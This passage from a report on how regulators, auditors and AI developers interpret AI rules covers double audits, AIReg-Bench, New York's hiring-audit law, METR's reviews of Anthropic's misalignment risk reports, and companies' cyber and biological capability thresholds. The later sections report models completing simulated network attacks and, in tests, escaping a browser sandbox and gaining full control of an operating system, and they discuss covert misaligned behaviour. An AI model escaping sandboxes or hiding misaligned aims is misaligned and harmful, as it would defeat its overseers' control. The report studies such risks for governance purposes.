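| Does not comply | Complies | Does not comply | Her code has a bug or is unfinished |
| Complies | Does not comply | Does not comply | A bug is hiding a different reading |

A researcher who looked only at the programs would count the last case as a success.

In the second case, the interviewer can show the engineer the output and ask her to correct it. If she quickly finds a wrong sign or a missing line, the error was a bug. If she knows the right answer but can't work out a general test that produces it, the requirement is hard to implement even for someone who understands it. Several law students in the bankruptcy study had a similar difficulty.

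Recordings are useful because people forget or rationalise their decisions. In one bankruptcy team, the programmer found an error, tried slightly different inputs, and told his partner that the tool "worked completely fine" when the error didn't reappear. That error was a bug, whereas the pair who discussed escaping fraud debts through a student loan had misread the law. Without the recordings, both might look like the same kind of fault in the finished tools. In a smaller example from the copyright study, one of the second coder's obligations has a zero in place of the letter O in the printed code, which is presumably a typing mistake and not evidence of how the coder read the Act.

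To test whether lack of time causes errors, the researcher can give a randomly chosen half of the teams twice as long. Errors that are equally common in both halves probably have another cause. The bankruptcy teams don't seem to have run short of time. They took about three hours on average, including a warm-up exercise, and all stopped early even though they were paid by the hour for up to five hours. But the computer scientists spent a median of seven minutes researching the law, against 31 minutes for the law students. The computer scientists thought the task was simple, so a longer deadline might not have made them read more.

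### What small groups of students can show

Two of the 15 teams' tools were correct, or 13%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 38%. Even at the upper end, most comparable teams would get the structure wrong, though 15 teams are far too few to support some other conclusions.

The comparison between the two kinds of team is much weaker. One of six mixed teams succeeded, as did one of nine computer science teams. The confidence intervals for these success rates are roughly 3% to 56% and 2% to 44%, so a study this small could easily miss a severalfold increase in success from adding a legal expert. Escher and colleagues are right that adding a lawyer did not lower the error rate in their sample, but their recordings of how the lawyers' knowledge got lost are better evidence than the two success rates.

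A large enough difference shows up even in a small sample. All six mixed teams saw that "undue hardship" was ambiguous, and none of the other nine did. If having a lawyer had made no difference, the chance that the six teams that noticed were exactly the six with lawyers would be 1 in 5,005.

Nearly all of these participants were students or research assistants. The computer scientists in the bankruptcy study had some industry experience, but Escher and colleagues warn against applying their results to companies with large budgets, long timelines and standard engineering practices. Engineers at such companies review each other's code, which should catch many bugs but may not catch misreadings, because the reviewer may have learned the same meaning of "robustness" as the engineer who wrote the code. None of the experiments involved an AI requirement, and in all of them participants encoded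 rules about people's conduct or rights rather than testing a product.

Building tasks are therefore better for discovering how engineers can misread a requirement than for estimating how many do. They also take more of engineers' time. Fifteen teams of two engineers working for two days would take 60 person-days, while 50 engineers could each judge a dozen vignettes in about an hour. A sensible study would run a few building tasks first, turn the unexpected choices into vignettes, and give those to a larger sample.

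### What developers declare on Hugging Face

Developers also publish statements about the AI Act without researchers asking them to. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched the public pages of Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, datasets and applications. They collected repositories created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. Only 1,394 of more than 4.2 million repository cards (the pages that describe each item), or about one in 3,000, mentioned the Act in a relevant way.

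Around 81% of those cards contained a short statement about compliance or responsibility. Some owners wrote that their model complied, and others wrote that users in the EU were responsible for following the rules. Two coders classified the records independently and agreed closely (kappa = 0.93), so the categories were clear. But these statements give almost no information about how the owners interpret the Act, because they mostly covered who had to comply and not how the owners had done so. Owners whose cards didn't mention the Act weren't necessarily breaking the law. A developer may publish the required documents without naming the Act, and the study excluded text in languages other than English.

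Counts from public pages can also exaggerate how many people hold a view. Users alleged violations in 15 discussions, but one person opened ten of them, and in three cases other users reported that person for spam.

The most revealing statements came from nine cards whose owners claimed that the Act, or part of it, did not apply to them. One owner wrote that a model was not a "general-purpose AI model" because the Act's threshold targets models trained with more than 10²³ floating-point operations, or basic computer calculations. The Act's definition has no such threshold. The number comes from the Commission's guidelines, which are not legally binding and offer it as an indication. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues add that a model outside the definition may still be subject to other duties, depending on its use.

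The owner misread the definition if we judge the answer by the Act, but the answer might be close to correct if we judge it by the guideline of the Commission, which enforces the duties on these models. A single card can't show how common this reading is, but a researcher could test for it by giving engineers two vignettes about models that can do the same wide range of tasks, one trained with slightly less than 10²³ operations and the other with slightly more. An engineer who classifies the two models differently and cites only the number of operations is treating the guideline as the law.

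## Checking whether auditors agree

An engineer who reads Article 15 as its drafters intended can still fail an audit if the auditor reads it differently, so auditors need testing as much as engineers do. They are also easier to test, because they already write verdicts with reasons as part of their job. The researcher mainly has to add a second auditor who doesn't know what the first one decided.

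### Running a double audit

In a double audit, two or more assessors judge the same system separately. The steps are:

1. A coordinator freezes the evidence file, including the documentation, test results and logs, and removes the company's own conclusions about whether it complies. Every assessor gets an identical copy.
2. The coordinator splits the legal text into separate requirements. In Article 15, for example, the appropriate level of robustness is one item and the duty to declare accuracy metrics is another.
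3. The assessors come from different organisations and have no contact with each other or with the company.
4. For each requirement, each assessor gives a verdict, a confidence rating and a reason, as in a vignette study, and cites the passages she relied on. She also writes down what she took the key word to mean, and which new fact would reverse her verdict.
5. If an assessor asks for more evidence, the coordinator records the request but answers it only after all the first verdicts are in. Everyone then sees the answers and can revise.
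6. The coordinator sorts each disagreement by its cause, and also compares the reasons behind the agreements.

Suppose one auditor fails the credit scorer because brokers can raise an applicant's score by splitting a debt, and another auditor passes the scorer. The coordinator shows the second auditor the passage about brokers, without saying what the first concluded, and asks how it affects her verdict.

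| The second auditor's reply | Cause of the disagreement | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| She missed the passage and would now fail the system | Oversight | More time, a checklist or another reader |
| She read it but thinks such brokers are rare, while the first auditor has met them at other banks | Different evidence | A shared record of how often it happens |
| She read it but thinks "robustness" does not cover applicants who game a form | Different reading | A clearer text |

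The coordinator should mix in some passages on which the auditors agreed, because otherwise auditors could infer from being asked about a passage that something is wrong with their answer. Sorting the disagreements also takes judgement, so a second person should sort them independently.

The coordinator can directly measure how often assessors overlook problems by planting a few obvious faults in the file. If the company states that it logs every decision but the logs for March are missing, an assessor who doesn't mention the gap has overlooked it, however she interprets "appropriate".

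Giving every auditor the same files makes the comparison fair but removes a normal source of disagreement. In practice, auditors decide whom to interview and which logs to request, so two of them may leave the same company with different facts. To measure this too, a researcher can let each auditor collect their own evidence for a few of the systems.

The main obstacle to auditing systems a second time is cost. In their study of AI Act assessments, Marino, Hunter and colleagues cite estimates that a single assessment takes up to two and a half days and costs up to €7,500. At that rate, a second audit of 20 systems would cost about €150,000. Their own study was cheaper because it used invented companies.

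### Six legal experts and 120 invented files

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can assess compliance with the AI Act. The researchers needed human verdicts for comparison, and collecting them involved most of the steps of a double audit.

The researchers had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, 15 for each of eight uses, including credit scoring, exam proctoring and emergency dispatch. Each excerpt covered one of five articles of the Act: Article 9 on risk management, 10 on data, 12 on record-keeping, 14 on human oversight or 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The model first invented a system, then a way it might breach the article, and then wrote the documentation. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards breaches,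 which the model had to make subtle.

Six people with legal training judged the excerpts, with three assigned to each. Two were qualified attorneys, three were law graduates and one was a law student, and all listed regulation as a specialism. After a training session and an hour studying the Act, they spent about 20 minutes on each excerpt, or about 120 hours in total. They scored the probability that the system complied from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), and explained in up to 750 characters why the score was neither higher nor lower. The instructions told them to ignore any claims of compliance in the documentation and not to choose 3 just because they were unsure.

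Krippendorff's alpha for the compliance scores was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues call moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Two of the six experts accounted for much of the disagreement. On average, one scored 0.917 points too low and the other 0.600 points too high, a gap of about a point and a half on a five-point scale. Without them, alpha rises to 0.786. The researchers rightly kept both in their analysis, since dropping outliers after seeing their scores would make any panel look more consistent.

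The rise in agreement suggests that much of the disagreement was about strictness. Practicing together on a few files might reduce that disagreement without any change to the law. But removing two people also removes any unusual readings they had, so differences in strictness may not explain all of the improvement. Real companies also can't remove the strictest and most lenient auditors from the market.

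The experts disagreed most on Articles 10 and 15, where the three scores for an excerpt had average standard deviations of 0.638 and 0.612. For comparison, scores of 2, 3 and 3 have a standard deviation of 0.47, and scores of 2, 3 and 4 have one of 0.82. The experts' scores for a typical Article 15 excerpt therefore differed by about a point, which is enough to separate a "moderate" from a "high" probability of compliance.

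The widest split in the set was over a credit scorer, which one expert scored 1 under Article 9 and the other two scored 5. All three had the same excerpt and article, so different evidence probably doesn't explain the split, although they could look things up elsewhere. Either one side overlooked something or they disagreed about what risk management requires.

The written reasons can help to separate these causes. Marino and colleagues print one such example in full, a traffic system that its provider had trained mostly on data from affluent city centres. Outlying districts had about 35% of the road network but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports, and the system rated the risk there 17% too low. The provider reweighted the data, which only partly solved the problem, and warned users about the rest. The experts gave the system scores of 2, 3 and 3 under Article 10.

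The experts gave similar scores for different reasons. The one who gave 2 thought it unreasonable to treat rich districts as a stand-in for poor ones, and would have scored it lower if Article 10 had clearer limits. One of the two who gave 3 complained that the provider had not reported what its corrections achieved. The other wrote that no measures were in effect beyond the warnings, so they appear to have missed the reweighting.

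Marino and colleagues have published all 360 scores with their explanations. A researcher could sort the disagreements by cause without hiring auditors, ideally starting with the files on Article 15.

This is closer to the AI Act than any of the evidence from health care or bankruptcy, but it measures only whether the experts agree with each other. None of the six wrote the Act, and the researchers did not treat the planted breaches as correct answers. The scores for the probability of compliance are also ambiguous, because an expert might give a 3 when sure the system is borderline or when they don't know. Working auditors might agree more than this panel because they have more experience, or less because they have to gather the evidence themselves. The compliance experts the researchers interviewed said there is still no universal standard even for which documents to consult.

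### Why matching the median settles nothing

Marino and colleagues then gave the same files to ten language models and compared each model's score with the median of the three experts' scores. In this table, kappa is quadratically weighted, so large differences count much more than small ones.

| Model | Kappa with the median expert | Same score | Model more lenient | Model stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
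| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 57.5% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 58.3% | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 52.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 46.7% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 53.3% | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | 41.7% | 22.5% | 35.8% |
| o3 | 0.723 | 38.3% | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | 40.0% | 39.2% | 20.8% |
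| o3 mini | 0.624 | 44.2% | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score was within one point of the median on 113 of the 120 files. All ten models are more than a year old, and current ones would probably do better.

The kappa of 0.863 measures how closely the model matched the experts' median score, while the alpha of 0.651 measures how closely the experts agreed with each other. The higher figure therefore does not show that the model could replace the experts. For example, one expert gave the credit scorer a 1, meaning a very low probability of compliance, and the other two gave it a 5. The median is 5, so a model that gives 5 gets full marks, just as it would if all three experts had given 5. A model that matched the median on every file would have a kappa of 1, but the experts' alpha would still be 0.651, because it depends only on their own scores.

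The median also depends on who is on the panel. If a stricter colleague who gave 1 had replaced one of the two experts who gave 5, the median would have fallen from 5 to 1. The model's answer, which matched the median exactly, would then have been off by four points, even though the file and the law were the same.

A fairer comparison leaves out one expert at a time and checks whether the model or the missing expert is closer to the other two. Marino and colleagues did this on 60 files, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was at least as close as the missing expert 91% of the time. That makes its judgments reasonable to use alongside the experts' judgments, but it doesn't show that the model interprets the Act correctly.

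The models also disagree with each other. Kappa between pairs ranged from 0.92 for GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini to 0.45 for o3 and o3 mini, which come from the same company. A provider would often have received a better score by checking its documentation with o3 mini than with o3. The prompt also affected the results. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh reduced its average leniency from 0.458 points to 0.125, but also reduced its kappa with the median from 0.775 to 0.722. When the researchers withheld the text of the article, GPT-4o's kappa was still 0.654. It may have learned the Act in training, or it may have judged partly by how sound the documentation looked.

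Yang, Kim and Yoon (2026) similarly compared the consensus of human experts with scores from *PASTA*, a tool that uses language models to check a description of an AI system against five laws and policies in under two minutes, for about $3. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the cases in the same order, was 0.761 for whether a provision was relevant to the system and 0.626 for whether the system violated it. It seems reasonable that agreement would be higher on which rules apply than on whether someone has broken them.

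Between 87% and 94% of the tool's scores were within one point of the experts'. If the scale is short, this is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. For example, an assessor who gave every AIReg-Bench file a 3 without reading it would be within one point of 54% of the experts' scores. A consensus, like a median, also removes the differences between experts, so close agreement with it cannot show that two experts working alone would give a company the same answer.

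In a double audit, a cheap model is more useful for finding passages that the human assessors missed than for breaking ties. Anyone can check whether a log entry it cites is there, but its reading of a word like "appropriate" is only one more interpretation.

### One problem or seventeen

New York City has had something like a double audit of an AI law. Its Local Law 144 covers employers that use automated tools to screen job candidates or choose whom to promote. These employers must commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of the results "clearly and conspicuously" on a website, and notify candidates that they use the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how well the department had enforced it between July 2023 and June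 2025.

The law firm DLA Piper summarises that review in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had examined the posted bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors looked at the same set and found at least 17 potential cases.

These are counts of problems, not of companies, so they don't give an agreement score. If each of the 17 problems belonged to a different company, and the department's one case was among them, the two reviews would agree on 16 of the 32 companies, and kappa would be about 0.06. If a few companies had several problems each, agreement would be higher.

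Most of the gap probably came from work the department skipped. The state's auditors found that it had not used its own enforcement workbook and had not consulted the city's technology office when deciding about possible violations. It also handled complaints poorly, with 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reaching the department. The law's main duties are also closer to rules than to standards. Two people who both check whether a bias audit is dated within the past year, or whether a summary gives the required impact ratios, which compare how the tool treats different groups, will rarely disagree.

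Some of the disagreement may still have been over interpretation. Whether a summary two clicks below the careers page is "conspicuous" is a matter of judgement, and the state's auditors called their findings only potential violations. The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, but these concerned its procedures, so it didn't necessarily accept all 17 findings. The Comptroller also had a reason to look hard, since the review was meant to find weaknesses in the department's work.

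A small experiment could settle the matter by having reviewers from both offices go through the same 32 audits again, each using the workbook and without contacting each other. Any disagreement caused by skipped steps should disappear, and whatever remained would come from the law's wording. For the AI Act, the case mainly shows that a raw gap between two assessors can be misleading, because rewriting Local Law 144 would have done little for a department that wasn't following its own checklist.

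### The same verdict for different reasons

Auditors can also agree on a verdict but disagree about almost all the reasoning behind it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that there is little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which the AI company's models pursue aims their developers did not intend. In support, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from most other kinds of misalignment.

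Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the evaluation group METR, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave much less weight to the alignment training and the safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

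Two verdicts of "low" would count as a perfect match in an agreement score, even though Anthropic and METR reached them for different reasons. The difference will matter as soon as the models improve. If a new model had strong covert capabilities, Anthropic could still rely on its other claims, but METR would have lost its main reason for thinking the risk low. Each assessor in a double audit should therefore state on the form what would reverse her verdict, because auditors who name different facts could disagree once one of those facts changes.

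METR's reviewers started from Anthropic's own conclusion and worked only from its internal version of the report, so their review was not a double audit. They may have agreed more readily than if they had been given the raw evidence without a conclusion. Anthropic could also veto publication or redact any part of the review, though it redacted nothing and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions.

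An audit form should also have separate questions for whether a system is safe enough and whether the company has shown that it is. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. An assessor can agree with METR's conclusion and still believe the claim is true. If one auditor judges whether the system is safe and another judges whether the company has shown it, they will seem to disagree even though they may not.

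METR had much more access when it reviewed the same subject in the August report, and the two parties' overall verdicts again matched. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Comparing only the overall risk verdicts would have missed this doubt about the threshold.

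METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that, even with more access, much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so an outsider can't repeat the assessment from the published version. A real double audit of a leading AI company would require the company to give two auditors the same confidential access.

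### The auditors due by 31 December

Several more such auditors should soon be at work in the United States. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies will also form internal safety teams. These plans carry out voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September.

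Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are due to start, so auditors who start on time will have to begin without them. It is also unclear whether the standards will cover how auditors should reach a verdict. For example, a standard might require a company to have a process for reviewing dangerous capabilities but leave each auditor to decide whether a particular review was good enough.

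In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warned in September that people were talking about auditing before the science could support it. She pointed out that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. If she is right, auditors will have to supply their own criteria, and two competent auditors could easily choose different ones.

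That makes an early comparison more useful, though agreement would prove little while the methods are in doubt. Before the audits begin, all the auditors could judge the same file about a fictional AI company, with a dozen requirements and a few planted faults, so no real company would have to reveal anything. If each of the six companies hired a different firm, every requirement would produce 15 pairs of verdicts, and the written reasons would show which words the firms had read differently.

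## Comparing what developers count as a dangerous capability

Two auditors at different AI companies can interpret every word the same way and still reach different verdicts on similar models, because each company writes its own safety framework. A safety framework is a published policy on when a model's capabilities call for stronger safeguards. Its capability thresholds set the level of a dangerous capability at which the company must act.

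The frameworks have much the same parts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's 2025 catalogue of 12 published policies. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, eight had conditions for halting development, and all 12 had some way of holding the company to account. These counts don't show whether two companies would both act on a given model, which a researcher can find out only by applying both companies' thresholds to it.

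### Coding the thresholds

1. Collect the current version of every framework, including any that a company wrote to comply with a law, and note the version and date.
2. Copy out the exact wording of each threshold.
3. Have two people independently code each threshold for the actor the model would help, the size of the help, the baseline for comparison, the severity of the harm, the evidence required, and what the company must do next.
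4. Calculate kappa for each of these fields separately, before the coders discuss their differences.
5. Take one published evaluation file, such as a model's system card, and remove the developer's own conclusion.
6. Have both coders apply every threshold to the file and answer "crossed", "not crossed" or "can't decide".

Separate kappas are useful because coders may agree about the evidence but disagree about the actor. For example, Google DeepMind's threshold for biological and similar weapons covers "low to medium resourced actors". Anterola and colleagues think this implies roughly the same expertise as the novices in other companies' thresholds. A second coder could take "resourced" to mean money and equipment, and so also count a trained biologist without funding.

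The first step can change the result, since companies revise their frameworks often. These are the versions compared here:

| Framework | Version | Cyber thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, July 2026 | None |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 3.0, September 2025 | One, about added expected harm |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 2, April 2025 | High and Critical, about what the model can do |
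| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Undated | Three tiers, the top two close to High and Critical |

Anterola and colleagues used the same Google DeepMind version in July 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but it was still applying the old thresholds in September. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. The middle cyber tier in that framework covers help to "small organizations", whereas the High threshold in the Preparedness Framework doesn't specify who is being helped.

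### Three models and a simulated network

A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do so by automating complete attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. Evaluators can test this by letting the model attack a simulated network. A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold if its help with high-impact attacks leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale". To apply this threshold, evaluators also need to know who will have access to the model, how many attacks those people will attempt and how much damage each attack would do.

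Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* listed sophisticated cyberattacks as a possible danger but left the threshold for later. Version 3.0 dropped the category, and the current version, 3.4 (2026), has thresholds only for two kinds of chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

Anterola and colleagues illustrate the consequences with two models from April 2026 that had both attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classified it as High, added safeguards and set up a programme to restrict access. Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. Anterola and colleagues consider this enough to meet OpenAI's definition of High, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for this capability.

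Anthropic (2026) explains in its notes on version 3.1 of the Responsible Scaling Policy that it may still pause development or take other measures when the policy does not require them. It also handles laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, which a researcher should code before concluding that Anthropic has no cyber threshold anywhere. However, the Responsible Scaling Policy has no sentence that outsiders could use to hold the company to a particular response.

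OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, is a more recent and harder test case. In it, the company concluded that its Astra model had reached the Critical level. A model reaches this level if it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In OpenAI's tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. In a test on 20 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, it found and used two more that were previously unknown.

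A coder could reasonably ask whether a browser and an operating system are "many" systems. OpenAI may have evidence that it didn't publish, and as the drafter it can say what it meant by the word. But two outsiders with only the published file could disagree, even though they accept every test result. One possible coding of the three models is:

| Threshold | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
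| OpenAI, High | Crossed | Crossed | Crossed |
| OpenAI, Critical | Not crossed | Can't decide | Crossed, if the examples amount to "many" |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Can't decide | Can't decide | Can't decide |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

The Google DeepMind entries marked "can't decide" lack an estimate of expected harm, which test results alone do not provide. Mythos Preview is marked "can't decide" under Critical for a different reason. UK government testers credited the model with finding a vulnerability by itself and with five novel exploits, but it's unclear whether that is enough to qualify.

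The evidence a company requires also affects when it acts. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, stated that the company could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra did. A company that acts when it can't rule a capability out would have acted 25 days before one that waits for positive evidence, even if their thresholds were worded identically.

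### What an expected-harm estimate adds

Anterola and colleagues propose translating the cyber thresholds into a common unit, the extra harm per year that a model would cause. For each type of attack:

added harm = (*N*₁ × *P*₁ × *h*₁) − (*N*₀ × *P*₀ × *h*₀)

*N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the damage per success. The first bracket describes the world with the model, and the second describes the world without it. Suppose that without the model, criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000, for an annual damage of $10 million. If the model raises the attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 3%, the damage rises to $18 million, so the added harm is $8 million. The researcher adds up the harm from all types of attack, then adjusts the total for how the company releases the model.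 If only trusted customers get access and this cuts the exposure to a tenth, the added harm in the example falls to $0.8 million.

Anterola and colleagues arrive at $67.9 billion a year for a model as capable as Mythos Preview that anyone could use through a public interface. They compare this with $1 billion, a figure they take from SB 53. To get below $1 billion, a company would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would bring.

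They acknowledge that these numbers are very uncertain. The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime causes $500 billion in damage worldwide each year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and many of the other inputs are their own guesses. It ignores how AI helps defenders, although about 73% of the total comes from common crimes such as phishing, where they think defensive AI is most mature. The $1 billion in SB 53 also refers to damage from a single incident, not from a year of small ones.

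The benchmark also does little to distinguish an exceptional hacking model from an ordinary chatbot. At a baseline of $500 billion, a 0.2% increase in cybercrime adds $1 billion, and a much weaker model might cause that increase by making phishing emails slightly more convincing. And Google DeepMind did not choose the number the benchmark uses for "severe."

The approach is better at showing what the companies would have to measure. Unlike OpenAI's High threshold, it separates what the model can do from who can use it, and it gives an auditor specific things to check, such as how often the company's identity checks let the wrong person through.

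Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards once a model completes the 32-step attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes). This trigger does not depend on the dollar figures. Both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have met it, so their developers would have had to act together.

As written, though, the rule is less robust than they intend. They require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero so that a single lucky success can't decide the matter, but with the interval they chose, a single success is always enough. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 40% chance of meeting the rule in 10 attempts and a 99% chance in 100. A better rule would fix the number of attempts and require, say, a lower bound above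 5%.

The line is also looser than OpenAI's own practice. The first model OpenAI treated as High for cyber, GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, failed all ten attempts at the simulated attack. That model was later the subject of a dispute over whether OpenAI had followed its framework.

### Agreement about novices in biology

Developers' biological thresholds look much more alike. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, compares the frameworks of six member companies. It concludes that the companies typically ask whether a model could significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. This table codes the closest threshold in each framework. The Amazon, Meta and Microsoft wording dates from May 2025.

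| Company | Who gets help | How much | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not a subject expert | "Material uplift" | Other public research or tools |
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | "Significantly help" | Not stated in the threshold |
| Google DeepMind | "Low to medium resourced actors" | "Uplift" that adds severe expected harm | Not stated in the threshold |
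| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skills | Enough to succeed at complex procedures | Tools currently available |
| Microsoft, Critical | A "low-skilled actor" | "Significantly lowers the barriers" | Not stated in the threshold |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools available in 2021 |

Despite their similarities, the frameworks differ on who counts as a novice. Someone with a science education has the "basic technical background" that Anthropic and OpenAI describe, but Microsoft gives a person with a STEM education as an example of a "medium-skilled" actor. Giving that person meaningful help with a known weapon would count as High under Microsoft's framework, one level below the Critical threshold in the table.

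The baselines can matter even more. Suppose a laboratory gives novices a harmless practice task, and that 5% succeed with the tools of 2021, 8% with those of 2023, 16% with the best public tools of today and 20% with a new model. (All these figures are invented.)

| Baseline | Success without the model | Success with the model | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 tools | 5% | 20% | 4 times |
| 2023 tools | 8% | 20% | 2.5 times |
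| Today's public tools | 16% | 20% | 1.25 times |

If "significant" means at least doubling the success rate, the model crosses the threshold against either of the old baselines but not against today's tools. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a fixed baseline year stops the standard from slipping as public tools improve, but may become unrealistic as the world changes. Anthropic's May 2025 threshold used online resources from 2023 as its baseline, and its current threshold for known weapons no longer mentions them.

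### Putting a number on "significant"

The Frontier Model Forum also concedes that nobody has defined "significant", so each developer has to use its own judgement. A researcher can measure how far those judgements differ by giving the invented trial to the staff who make threshold decisions at several companies. All of them are told that 10% of novices succeed without the model, and they state the lowest success rate with the model that they would call a significant increase. The wording is randomised so that a third of them see "significant", a third see "meaningful" and a third see "material". If answers range from 12% to 40% within each group, the companies mostly agree on wording rather than on a threshold. If answers are similar within each group but differ between groups, the choice of adjective affects the threshold, and the companies should settle on one adjective.

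The form should also include a question on whether raising a success rate from 1% to 2% is as significant as raising it from 20% to 40%. Both double the rate, but the first adds one success per 100 attempts and the second adds 20.

According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic treated a twofold improvement as a signal in its own trials of how much a model improves people's written protocols. Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the results could hardly distinguish a model just below the threshold from one just above it. A published threshold also needs a rule for uncertain results.

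The wording of Anthropic's higher biological threshold was broader than the company intended. In April 2026, the threshold covered models that "significantly help" threat actors with weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that, at face value, many models already gave such help. It considered that reading too literal and decided that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold. An outside auditor who applied the text as written would have disagreed with Anthropic.

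Anthropic revised the wording in May. The threshold now covers models that can replace scarce experts, so that a well-resourced team would not need to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. In the footnotes, "small number" means, for example, hundreds, and the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs. Coders can apply this description more easily than the word "significantly", though they still have to judge whether a model replaces the specialist.

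Numbers also help in comparing thresholds for automated AI research, which concern the speed of progress. Anthropic's threshold includes a doubling of the rate, or two years' worth of progress in one year. OpenAI's requires progress five times as fast as before "for several months". If "several" means three, OpenAI's threshold implies 15 months' worth of progress in three months. Both thresholds then put AI 12 months ahead of the trend, so Anterola and colleagues treat them as equivalent. If "several" means six, OpenAI's puts it 24 months ahead. A model that doubled the speed of progress for years would cross Anthropic's threshold without reaching OpenAI's.

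### Why biology yields no number

Anterola and colleagues also tried to calculate expected harm for biology, but could not produce a usable threshold. For cyberattacks, they have damage surveys, crime reports and simulated networks. For sophisticated biological attacks, there have been almost no attempts in the modern era, nobody has observed the full chain from planning to release, and the casualties are hypothetical. Experts can estimate each quantity but cannot check their estimates against past attacks.

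The available tests also cover different parts of the problem. Models do very well on some tests of knowledge and planning, but evaluators have few ways to measure how much models help with practical stages such as producing and delivering a weapon. Anterola and colleagues found no single test that covers every stage, still leaves models room to improve, and has support from several organisations.

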